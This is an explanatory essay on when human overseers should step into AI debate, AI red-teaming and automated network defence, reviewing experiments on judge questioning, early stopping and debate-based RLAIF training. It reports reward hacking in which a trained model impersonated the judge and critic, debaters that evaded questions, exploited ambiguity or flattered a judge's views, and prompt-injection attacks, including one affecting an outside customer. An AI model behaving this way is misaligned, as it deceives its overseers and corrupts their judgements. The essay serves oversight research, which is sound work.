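# When human overseers should hold back from intervening in AI-versus-AI processes

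## What counts as intervening in an AI-versus-AI process

Researchers and companies now set AI systems against each other. Two systems may argue opposite sides of a question, one may attack another to find its weaknesses, or one may defend a computer network that another is trying to break into. An *AI-versus-AI process* is any procedure in which AI systems act against or check each other and the result depends on their exchange. The *overseer*, the person responsible for the process, can usually make some changes to it while it runs. These changes can make the result better or worse, and it is often hard for the overseer to tell which.

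*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates one such process with a question about vacations. A person asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, where to go. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply left that might change the person's mind, and the person then judges who won.

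### Four ways to step in

Suppose the person speaks before the end. They might ask Bob what the expedited service costs, or mention that they hate the cold. Alice and Bob keep arguing, but now about the cost or the cold. This is *steering*, in which the overseer lets the AI systems keep acting but directs them with a question, a hint or a comment.

*Stopping* means pausing the process or ending it before its planned end. An overseer may be tempted to do this early, but Irving and colleagues use an example about choosing a vacation to explain why a debate should not end as soon as the judge feels able to decide. After Bob's first answer, Bali may look like the obvious choice because the person has forgotten about the passport. After the next reply, Alaska may look obvious because the person has never heard of expedited passport service.

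An *override* replaces one of a machine's decisions with a human's. For example, a person deletes Alice's objection about the passport, types in one about the rainy season, and lets the two continue from there. In a *takeover*, the person assumes control of a task that automation was performing, for example, by switching Bob off and arguing for Bali themselves. Both are odd things to do in a debate but ordinary on a computer network, where an analyst overrides an automated defender by unblocking an account it has blocked, and takes over by shutting the defender off and working by hand.

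These interventions require very different amounts of effort from the person. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) ranks interventions by how much planning they require, on the view that planning makes them mentally demanding. Asking Bob a question takes a few seconds' thought. Arguing Bob's side requires understanding everything that has happened so far, which psychologists call situation awareness, and someone who has only been watching may not have it.

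The rules of a debate can allow the judge to intervene. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) gave human judges a turn in every round, in which they could question either debater. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gave judges more control, though most of the debaters were humans standing in for future AI systems. On each turn, the judge wrote comments, showed the debaters how probable each answer looked, and chose whether to continue. Debates of this sort are *interactive*. In a *static* debate, such as those in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the judge only reads the finished transcript and so cannot affect the debate.

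Some cases are borderline. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes AI agents attacking a test network that other AI agents defend. In long sessions, the attacking agent occasionally paused to wait for instructions, and the operator typed only "continue". Strictly speaking, this was an intervention, because the attack would otherwise have stalled, but it could hardly have carried any of the operator's opinions into the attack.

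### Before, during and after

A person intervenes only by acting between the first statement and the last. Before the debate, they choose the question, the debaters, the word limit and the instructions for judging. Afterwards, they give the verdict, read the transcript and perhaps retrain the systems. These actions don't count as intervening, though any of them may matter more than a question asked in round two.

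The term "human oversight" tends to cover several stages without distinguishing them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. Their examples of intervening range from correcting one output or halting a process to redesigning the whole system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which contains the human-oversight rule of the EU's AI Act, includes both safeguards that a provider builds in before sale and a person's power to override an output or press a "stop" button. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that people have a role during design, at run time and in reviewing failures afterward, but notes that the term in its narrower sense refers to the run-time role.

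In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish three kinds of oversight by timing. *Anticipatory* oversight means setting limits in advance on what a system may do. *Synchronous* oversight means watching it live, with the means to correct it. *Asynchronous* oversight means reviewing what it did and adjusting how it will behave next time. Only synchronous oversight can change the result in progress, so the question of holding back arises only there. An overseer who has set tight limits beforehand and will read the logs afterwards can refrain from intervening during the process without abandoning it. Baum and Laux see some value even in watching without intervening, because the overseer is there to catch a bad output.

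The verdict in a debate is slightly awkward to classify, because the judge settles the result without interfering in the debate. Baum and Laux's distinction between gates and switches accounts for this. They call a person a *gate* if the process cannot produce an output without them, and a *switch* if the process runs by itself and the person can redirect it. A debate has no result without a verdict, so a judge giving one acts as a gate. A judge who cuts the debate short acts as a switch. One person can hold both roles, but they lose some critical distance because they are overseeing a process they take part in. A gate is also not necessarily an overseer, since a person who must click "approve" before each of an AI agent's actions may click without looking.

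### What each process is for

Whether an intervention helps depends on what would have counted as a good result, and that differs between the three processes.

In a *debate*, the good result is a true verdict on a question that the judge could not have settled alone. Irving and colleagues make the game zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The method rests on their claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They leave it to experiment whether that holds for a given kind of question and judge.

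They support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that sorts problems by how much computation they need. Let *q* be the question and *H* a judge who can only do quick checks. If one system proposes an answer *x* and the judge checks it, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), meaning there is an answer that passes. If an opponent may then make any reply *y*, the form becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), meaning there is an answer that passes whatever the opponent says. Each further statement adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, and both sides play perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains whatever a computer can solve in a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

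Their example is counting prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are below a million, and how many of those lie below half a million. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves is false too, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half, Bob points again, and after about twenty rounds they disagree over a single number, which the judge can test without counting anything. Most of the exchange's value comes at the end, because a judge who stopped it after ten rounds would have a disputed count over roughly a thousand numbers and no quick way to check it.

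*Red-teaming* means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards institute, calls it a "structured testing effort", often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a version with AI on both sides. OpenAI trained one model to attack while a group of other models learned to resist. The attacker earned reward for causing a valid failure in a defender, for instance by a *prompt injection*, an instruction that someone plants in an email or web page for the defender to read as it works. The defenders earned reward for resisting and still finishing their original tasks. Each scenario specified what the attacker could control, such as part of a file, and what counted as a successful attack.

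That last item is hard to establish. *GreyZone* (2026) points out that a system's reply may look like compliance when the forbidden action never happened, and that real effects elsewhere may leave no trace in the reply. The good result here is a valid measurement of weaknesses. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats this rate as an estimate whose meaning changes if any part of *M* = (*s*, *D*, *C*) changes. Here *s* is the criterion of success, *D* is the range of harmful goals that the attacks pursue, and *C* is the conditions, including the attacker's resources and information.

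*Containment* means keeping a system's actions, or the harm from them, within set limits. In computer security, where the harm comes from an intruder, the *Containment* page of AWS's guide to security incidents describes it as keeping an incident small and limiting the effects of unauthorized use. The word also covers the barriers around a test that keep an attacking AI from reaching anything real.

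Researchers study the automated form in simulations. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) uses a small simulated company with five user machines, three business servers, and an operations network around one critical server. An attacking agent starts with access to a user machine and works its way toward the critical server. A defending agent monitors the network, sets decoys, removes the attacker's tools, and restores machines. The defender succeeds if it keeps the harm within limits without causing more disruption than the organization can tolerate.

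Containment is delicate because it can also harm the organization being defended. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which proposes a design for an automated defender, describes an attacker who has stolen the login of a network's chief administrator. The defender can restrict the account, but it has no safe way to repair the damage by itself. If the restriction ends too soon, the attacker regains access with the stolen login. If it never ends, the harm to the organization keeps growing. At some point the defender has to hand the case to a human operator, with enough context for the operator to finish the job. Such problems may explain why people are more involved in defense than in attack. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that attacking agents largely run without human approval, while defending agents are much more likely to wait for it.

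### How stepping in could make a result worse

There are at least five ways, all of them hypotheses. Each has a plausible mechanism that experiments and accident records may or may not support.

The most obvious reason to hold back is that the overseer knows less than the AIs and adds a worse opinion. Debate is meant for questions on which the judge is less capable than the debaters. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) notes the irony that developers build many AI systems to outdo human experts, and the same experts then have to supervise them. People who trust such a system too little, or themselves too much, may override outputs that were right.

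An intervention also reveals the overseer's beliefs to the AI systems, as when a judge asks three times about beaches. In Michael and colleagues' design, debaters could see the judge's current probabilities, and each debater's score rose with the final probability of its own answer. This gives a debater both the motive and the means to play to the judge's leanings. Carro and colleagues, who call the exploitation of a judge's biases *judge hacking*, recorded their judges' beliefs beforehand and kept them from the debaters. But seeing the judge's probabilities also shows an honest debater where the judge has gone wrong. Questions may even favor honesty. In OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post that accompanied the paper, staff who played a simple debate game among themselves explain that they usually limited how often the judge could ask for information, out of fairness to the liar,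 because inventing a detailed lie is hard.

In red-teaming, a hint from the overseer may spoil the measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine one attack method that succeeds 65% of the time and another that succeeds 40% of the time. If the overseer had given the first attacker a hint halfway through, the two tests would have been run under different conditions, and nobody could say how much of the gap came from the hint. It would be like their example of a meaningless comparison, between three-year survival under one medical treatment and two-year survival under another. The hint might still have exposed a real vulnerability, so giving it could be reasonable if the team only wants to repair the system and doesn't need to report a rate.

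Interventions can come too late. Baum and Laux mention automatic emergency braking, which happens too fast for the driver to correct, so the only useful thing a person can do is adjust its sensitivity in advance. On a network, a late intervention might be worse than none, because an analyst who locks an account after the intruder has moved on only locks out colleagues.

An intervention can also conflict with another safeguard. An operator who restores the administrator's account because staff are complaining may undo the only measure holding off the attacker. Stopping poses a particular problem when two systems oppose each other, because a person may control only one of them. Under Article 14, a stop should bring a system to a halt "in a safe state", but the state is not safe if the overseer halts a defender while the attacker keeps going.

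### Why it could still be needed

The overseer may have information that neither machine has. If two AIs, Alice and Bob, are arguing about passport offices, the overseer may know that a valid passport is in the desk drawer and could end the dispute with one sentence of steering. An operator may know that a strange login at three in the morning belongs to a contractor in another time zone. Knowledge alone is not enough, however. Sterz and colleagues require that an overseer also have real power over the outcome, enough self-control to act, and the intention to reduce the risk.

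Both machines may share an error. A debate brings out only what the debaters dispute, and they are often copies of one model, as in the experiments of Carro and colleagues. If Alice and Bob are both wrong about how long an expedited passport takes, neither will challenge the figure, and the debate will end in a bad answer unless someone outside it objects. But Irving and colleagues warn of a nearly identical situation in which the judge is wrong. The debaters agree on a premise, and the judge rejects it out of *belief bias*, the habit of rating an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. The two situations look the same to the overseer, because in both the machines agree with each other and seem mistaken.

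Finally, the process may be harming people outside it. OpenAI tried its attacking model on an AI-run vending machine in its own office, and one of the goals OpenAI set was to cancel the order of another customer, who had no part in the test. When an attack affects outsiders like this, or a defender starts cutting off people who have nothing to do with the intrusion, an overseer may have good reason to stop the process even if that ruins the measurement.

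## Human judges who question debaters or end a debate early

Irving and colleagues gave the judge no role until the debate was over. Later researchers who used human judges often let them ask questions, and some let them decide when to end the debate.

### Why the judge was meant to wait

A half-finished debate is hard to judge. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, where an amateur watching two professionals can count the score at the end and see who won, but usually can't tell which moves were mistakes, even once the game is over. They were discussing a different version of debate, in which the judge would rate every pair of statements separately, but the point applies equally to a judge who must decide in round two whether an argument needs help.

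Another reason not to question the debaters is that it can interfere with how a short debate settles a large question. All the relevant arguments, with the replies to them and the replies to those, form a tree far too big for a person to read. A debate follows a single path through the tree, which is informative because each debater had every reason to pick the strongest reply available. If Alice defends Alaska by bringing up the passport, she probably had nothing better. If the person then asks her about beaches, Alice and Bob will discuss beaches, and the path becomes partly the person's own choice. It no longer shows what two strong opponents thought would decide the question.

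This argument depends on the debaters being very good. Irving and colleagues make it for optimal play, which they accept no practical system will reach. If an honest debater overlooks the winning point, a question from the judge might bring it out. A judge who misreads a word in round one may also carry the mistake through to the verdict, because the debaters can't correct a misunderstanding they don't know about.

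Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after different statements to see whether the debate is converging. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side near the end, the method isn't working. This check works just as well if the debaters never see the judge's answers, so it can show what the judge thinks without steering the debate.

### Debaters who dodge the question

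A team at OpenAI tried debate with human debaters in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how one debater argued honestly for the right answer to a physics puzzle while the other argued for a worse one. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the judge must say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. The team wanted judges to get more than 90% of such questions right after at most ten minutes of reading.

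At first, the debaters exchanged free-form statements of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to show the transcripts to large numbers of online workers. The team came to suspect that judges needed to interact with the debaters, so it switched to better judges and let them do so. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when intelligent, motivated judges spent about an hour on one. The team gave no accuracy figures and had no comparable group of silent judges, so it didn't measure the effect of judges' questions. Still, its experience counts against the idea that a capable judge can fix a bad debate by asking good questions.

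The main problem was evasion. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly and its density varied. The dishonest debater understood the question but asked what "varying" meant, then added a new question to take control of the conversation. After a few such moves, the judge could no longer keep track of which questions had been answered. A judge can punish evasion in the verdict, but only after recognizing it, which can be hard because an honest debater might also ask for clarification.

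The team next imposed a structure in which both debaters stated a few short claims at the same time, then objected to each other's claims. The debate moved to a single disputed objection and continued this way until the judge had only a narrow disagreement to decide. The dishonest debater now relied on ambiguity. In an argument about a floating iceberg containing air, "the iceberg" could mean the ice together with the air or only the ice that remains after the air escapes. Each meaning made a different step of the argument true, and the dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the step under attack.

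Barnes and colleagues responded with *cross-examination*, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent. The copy has only the information the opponent had when making the original claim. If the honest debater asks what "the iceberg" means, the copy can't tell which answer will help the opponent later. The honest debater can then attack the step that a consistent answer makes false, or show the judge the contradiction if the answers vary. In theory this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check.

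A toy experiment by Irving and colleagues shows how much it can matter whether a debater has to commit to an answer. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit was in a picture, revealing six pixels between them to a third program, which judged. The honest program won 89% of the games when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74% when the liar could change its answer during the game.

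A question that the judge asks openly in the middle of a debate lacks this protection, because the debater knows how the argument has gone so far and can shape the answer accordingly. Cross-examination also takes place outside the main exchange, so it uses none of the judge's attention. People can't be copied, however, so the OpenAI team had to approximate the method, for instance by going back and replaying a debate when an answer was surprising. They thought this helped, but it didn't solve the problem of a long, flawed argument that neither debater understands well enough to fault. A question from the judge is unlikely to help there, since the honest debater doesn't know where the flaw is.

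Michael and colleagues tried debates with a silent judge in early pilots and abandoned them. The debaters took turns until both agreed to finish. They were often unsure whether they had refuted a point well enough, and an opponent could bait them into arguing it again. Judges had basic confusions that nobody cleared up. Many debates also ended too early because honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been. These trials were informal too, but they suggest that keeping the judge silent has drawbacks and that debaters are not necessarily better than judges at knowing when to stop.

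### Debaters who know their judge

A judge who talks also gives away information. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested how language models behave when they know something about the judge's outlook. The researchers asked four models 300 moral and controversial questions, several times each and in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model's position stayed consistent. They then described a judge whose outlook clashed with a model's position and asked the model which side it would prefer to argue. In one case, the model's position was that a person should do their duty, and the researchers described the judge as vindictive and drawn to vigilante justice.

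The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely abandoned their original position when the researchers left out the description. Having an opponent did not reliably prevent switching. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they would be arguing alone, but the two OpenAI models switched more often when they expected a debate.

Switching may even have been a poor tactic, because all four models were more persuasive when they argued for the position they had originally held. But Carro and colleagues had told the judge, another AI model, to be objective and not to play the character they had described. A judge who really held that character's views might have rewarded a flattering argument.

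The experiment shows that these models tailored their case to an audience. It doesn't show that tailoring leads to worse verdicts, because the questions had no agreed right answers. The models also learned about the judge before the debate and could choose a side. In most debate experiments, the researchers assign the sides, and a judge who asks questions reveals an opinion gradually. A debater can then change only its arguments, which is a milder form of adaptation that an honest debater can also use.

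### Questions compared with silence

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared human judges who could ask questions with judges who couldn't. The judges answered reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories of roughly five thousand words, which they were not allowed to read. Each question came with the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and the researchers used only questions that earlier readers with unlimited time had all answered correctly.

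Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo had the full story, and each argued for one of the answers. For each statement, GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen drafts and selected the one that looked most persuasive. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program checked each quotation against the text and marked the ones that matched. The judges knew to trust only marked quotations. Without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a story that supported it.

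Each debate lasted three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote at the same time, up to 150 words each. The judge could comment twice before the final statements in the interactive version, but not in the static version.

The researchers also tested *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and replies to questions. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge didn't know when. The consultant could write 300 words per round, so that judges in both procedures had the same amount to read.

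Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges and kept 21, choosing them for the quality of their explanations and their agreement with one another. The final test used 47 questions and produced 953 judgements. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, compared with 78% for consultancy and 88% for debate. Accuracy did not differ between static and interactive debate. This surprised the researchers, since asking questions should let judges direct a debate toward whatever they are most unsure about.

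How much can one conclude from identical accuracy? With four conditions, each had about 240 judgements. If *p* is the accuracy in both versions of debate and *n* the number of judgements in each, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is

1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.88 × 0.12/240) ≈ 0.058,

or about 6 percentage points in either direction. That is large compared with the number of mistakes. Silent judges were wrong about 12% of the time, so questions could have eliminated nearly half of the errors, or added half as many again, and the experiment might well have missed it.

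The true margin is probably wider. Each condition had only about five judgements per question, and these are not independent, because an awkward question can confuse everyone who judges it. Using the same questions in both conditions partly offsets this, since a hard question lowers both scores. Still, 47 questions about science-fiction stories are a narrow sample. The result makes a large benefit or harm from judges' questions unlikely, but a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

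The consultancy results can't narrow this down, although the names of the conditions suggest that they could:

| Condition | Who asks questions during the exchange | Who gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Nobody | A person |
| Interactive debate | The same person | A person |
| Static consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo | A person |
| Interactive consultancy | The same person | A person |

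In "static" consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant, and the human judge read the resulting exchange. Comparing the two kinds of consultancy therefore shows whether a person asks better questions than GPT-4-Turbo, but not whether questioning is better than no questioning, because every consultant was questioned.

The judges' mistakes may explain why their questions achieved so little. Khan and colleagues labelled the causes of all 161 wrong judgements, sometimes giving more than one cause. In 67% of the mistaken debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. Often it never used a sentence from the story that would have settled the matter. A judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know the sentence exists and can hardly ask for it.

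Ignored questions were a much smaller problem. The debater with the right answer failed to address the judge's concerns in 5% of the debates that judges got wrong. That figure includes static debates as well as interactive ones, so the share among debates where judges could ask questions may be about twice as high, though still small.

Questioning also worked poorly in consultancy, where judges needed it most. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to extract the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. When a consultant offers no evidence against its own side, the judge can't tell whether there is none or the consultant is hiding it. An opponent who has read the story can quote the missing passage. In this setting, at least, such an opponent was a better questioner than a judge who hadn't read the story.

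Researchers can also account for a judge's doubts without letting the judge question the debaters. When Khan and colleagues discarded static-debate verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, accuracy rose to 94% on the 65% of questions that remained. Combining the verdicts of up to six judges on each question, with more weight on confident verdicts, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Verdicts are easy to pool in static debate because any number of people can read the same transcript. An interactive debate follows one judge's questions, so a second judge with different doubts would need a new debate.

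These judges had debaters from late 2023. Newer models may answer a judge's questions more usefully, or may be better at exploiting what the questions reveal. No later trial with human judges seems to have repeated the comparison. Rahman and colleagues let judges question the debaters in 2025, but they compared debate with consultancy. Carro and colleagues used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, in 2026, but their debates were static. The closest additional evidence comes from Khan and colleagues themselves, who found that AI judges did slightly worse when another AI questioned the debaters for them.

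### Judges who decide when to stop

Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds partly because Michael and colleagues had seen judges end debates too soon. In that earlier experiment, which used the same kind of hidden story, the debaters could see the judge's current probabilities. The human debaters included undergraduates from New York University's debate team.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. Since judges could ask questions in both, the ten-point gap measures the value of having an opponent, not of asking questions. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, even though the judge could keep asking questions for as long as they liked. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, accuracy did not differ meaningfully between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). GPT-4 was bad at both debating and lying. Judges complained that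 they couldn't get it to produce new quotations, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier material, compared with 3% for people.

One debate that Michael and colleagues chose as an illustration shows how a judge's questions can help. The debate was about why a Russian agent named Pashkov sells weapons to some Cubans. Debater A said, correctly, that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats. Debater B said that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge put 70% on B, complained that A's evidence didn't mention weapons, and asked A how an ambulance was relevant.

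A pointed out that its evidence had mentioned weapons and explained that Pashkov needed the ambulance to change places with an American colonel. The judge admitted the mistake, moved to 60% for A, and asked how Pashkov had framed the Cubans. A quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' ammunition invoice in a stolen car, and the judge finished at 99% for A. A silent judge might have noticed the weapons on a second reading, but here A could see what needed correcting from the judge's comments and visible probabilities.

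A dishonest debater could have learned the same thing from the judge's probabilities. In 29% of the human debates that judges got wrong, or about 7 of 24, the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition the judge held. The experiment had no version with hidden probabilities, so we can't tell how many of those mistakes would have happened anyway. The judges also had few opinions to exploit at the start. They knew nothing about the stories, and in 91% of the debates their initial probabilities were between 45% and 55%. A judge would have many more opinions to reveal on a question about vaccines or immigration.

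Michael and colleagues tried to make stopping a considered decision by scoring the judges. A judge's score was

*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who gives the right answer 100% loses nothing on the first term. One who stays at 50% loses 1 point, or one *bit*, and one who gives the right answer only 10% loses 3.3. Confident mistakes are therefore expensive, while another round costs only 0.05.

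Consider a *calibrated* judge, meaning one who is right 80% of the time when claiming to be 80% sure. Before the cost of rounds, such a judge can expect a score of

0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2) ≈ −0.72.

At 90% sure, the same calculation gives −0.47. Moving from 80% to 90% gains about 0.25 bits, enough to offset five more rounds. Even moving from 90% to 92% gains 0.07, enough to offset one round. Moving from 50% to 60% gains only 0.03, which is not enough to offset a round, so a judge who looks just one round ahead might end a debate that starts slowly.

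Under this rule, judges should have continued until they were nearly certain or had stopped making progress, but many ended earlier. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges were put off by the effort of another round, which the formula left out. The score affected only a judge's place on a leaderboard, and judges were paid by the hour.

Overconfidence may also have played a part. When judges in human debates were at least 95% confident in an answer, they were right 88% of the time. A calibrated judge who is 95% confident expects to lose 0.29 bits by stopping. If the real chance of being right is 88%, the expected loss is about 0.58 bits, so the judge underestimates by about half how much another round might reduce the loss.

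The average score in human debates was −0.89, barely better than the −1 a judge would get by declaring the answers equally likely and stopping at once. When GPT-4 played the debaters, the average was −1.20, so by this measure the judges would have done better to skip the debates. The judges usually picked the right answer, but a few confident mistakes can outweigh many correct verdicts in the average score.

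### A compulsory extra round

Michael and colleagues found that in 25% of the human debates where the judge reached the wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after a single round. In another 8%, the judge had stopped immediately after changing sides. These percentages correspond to 6 and 2 of about 24 debates, so the evidence against early stopping comes from eight verdicts.

Stopping at those moments could cause a mistake. The debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's, so a judge who stopped after one round had not read a reply to either. A judge who stopped right after changing sides had adopted new reasoning that the losing debater had no chance to answer.

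But the eight cases are hard to interpret because the judges chose when to stop. Six mistakes after one round would be alarming if few debates ended that early, but not if a quarter of the correct verdicts also came after one round. Judges may stop early because a question is easy, which would make early stopping look safer than it is. They may also stop because they are tired or careless, and carelessness could be the real cause of the error. The researchers could assign several causes to the same mistake, and in 46% of the mistaken debates the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. A better test would randomly assign half of the judges who want to stop to read another round, then compare the two groups' verdicts.

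Michael and colleagues propose requiring at least one more round after the opening statements and after any change of sides. They also suggest rewarding accuracy more. About 130 of the 154 human debates ended in a correct verdict. If another round had corrected all eight early stops without causing new errors, the total would have been about 138, so the extra round could have raised accuracy from 84% to at most 90%.

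The real gain would almost certainly be smaller, because another round also gives the dishonest debater another chance. When Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds with AI judges, the extra rounds did not improve accuracy, and weaker judges got worse. However, of the 16 human judges who filled in a questionnaire during the preliminary trials, none said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful.

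Fixing the length in advance, as Khan and colleagues did, prevents early stopping, but the debaters then know which statement is their last, and nobody can answer it. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help judges with this kind of question. Michael and colleagues suspect this was partly because the debaters didn't expect to have to defend their claims. In Michael and colleagues' own debates, another round was always possible, so any false claim could be challenged.

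Having the last word can be an advantage. When Carro and colleagues had debaters speak in turn, their AI judge significantly favored the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. The second debater had an extra chance to attack and a final statement that went unanswered. A judge who stops such a debate early also decides whose claims get no reply.

Requiring a minimum number of rounds without fixing the end would avoid both problems, because the judge couldn't stop before hearing any replies and the debaters still wouldn't know which statement would be their last. Michael and colleagues suggested the compulsory round only after analyzing their mistakes, so they have no results for it. Trying it would add little work, since their human debates already averaged 2.7 rounds and the rule would affect only judges who wanted to stop after the first round or had just changed their minds.

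## Debates judged by a weaker AI, and what is left for people to do

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but training requires far more verdicts than people can give. Developers can have an AI model give them instead, a method known as *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF). A model attempts a task many times, an AI judge scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely, without anyone having to read anything during the process.

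The main danger is *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well. If the judge tends to believe confident writing, the model learns to write confidently. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a second AI that criticizes each attempt could prevent this (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026).

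### Training with and without a critic

The researchers used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. One AI, Alice, reasons in private and then writes a solution. A second AI, Bob, reads it, reasons in private, and writes a critique. The judge reads both and votes on whether Alice's final answer is right. It votes eight times because its verdicts vary. If six votes favor Alice, Alice earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.

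Alice and Bob are the same model in two roles. The algorithm trains Alice by comparing several solutions to the same problem, and Bob by comparing several critiques of the same solution. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The researchers froze it, so it did not learn during training. Alice started slightly below the judge's level but soon overtook it, imitating a future in which an older AI supervises a more capable one.

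For comparison, the researchers also trained the model with the judge but without Bob, and once with rewards based on the true answers. In the runs with a judge, they used the true answers only for measurement.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. Alice had learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or the absent Bob. These remarks appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

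A simple count of correct verdicts can hide this kind of decline, because a judge that accepts everything looks good when most solutions are right. Kenton and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

Here *TP* is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and *FN* is the number of right answers it rejects. *FP* is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and *TN* is the number of wrong answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

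Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.63. If Alice becomes more persuasive, and the judge accepts 69 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones, her average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.94, but the coefficient falls to 0.29.

With Bob, the coefficient stayed stable much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% with the true answers, so Bob closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The two-point gain is small and comes from four runs with Bob and three without. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

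The researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter when they added Bob, and a model that learns more slowly may take longer to discover how to fool the judge. But slower learning probably isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers matched earlier and later versions of the two players against each other, Alice seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, and had not started using the impersonations even late in training.

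How accuracy changed after its peak matters more than how high the peak was. Without Bob, an overseer could in principle stop the training when accuracy is highest, but on a task with no answer key they would see only the judge's scores, which are still rising when accuracy starts to fall. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak, so an overseer who stopped late would lose little accuracy.

### Changing the rules between runs

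The researchers intervened between runs, not during a debate. In early runs, Bob's critiques grew longer until Bob was winning on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed, in a post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. For later runs, the researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced Bob's reward in proportion to any excess. Bob could still reason in private at any length.

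Overriding the judge's verdicts would have been a poor substitute for the word limit. An override corrects one reward, but the judge's bias would have kept distorting all the others. Overriding also requires knowing the right answer, but someone who knows no mathematics can notice that one side wins nearly every time and keeps writing more.

Changing the reward also worked where instructions had failed. The default prompt told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. But Bob earned more when the judge rejected a solution, and late in training Bob rarely conceded. A prompt that told Bob to attack produced the same behavior. An overseer who paused training to ask Bob to be fair would probably have had as little effect as the default prompt.

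A subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that the word limit also blocks some substantive critiques, which would let flawed solutions through. The limit did not make Bob honest either. Bob still wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate some of this because they discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob's intended role to that of a defense attorney, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty.

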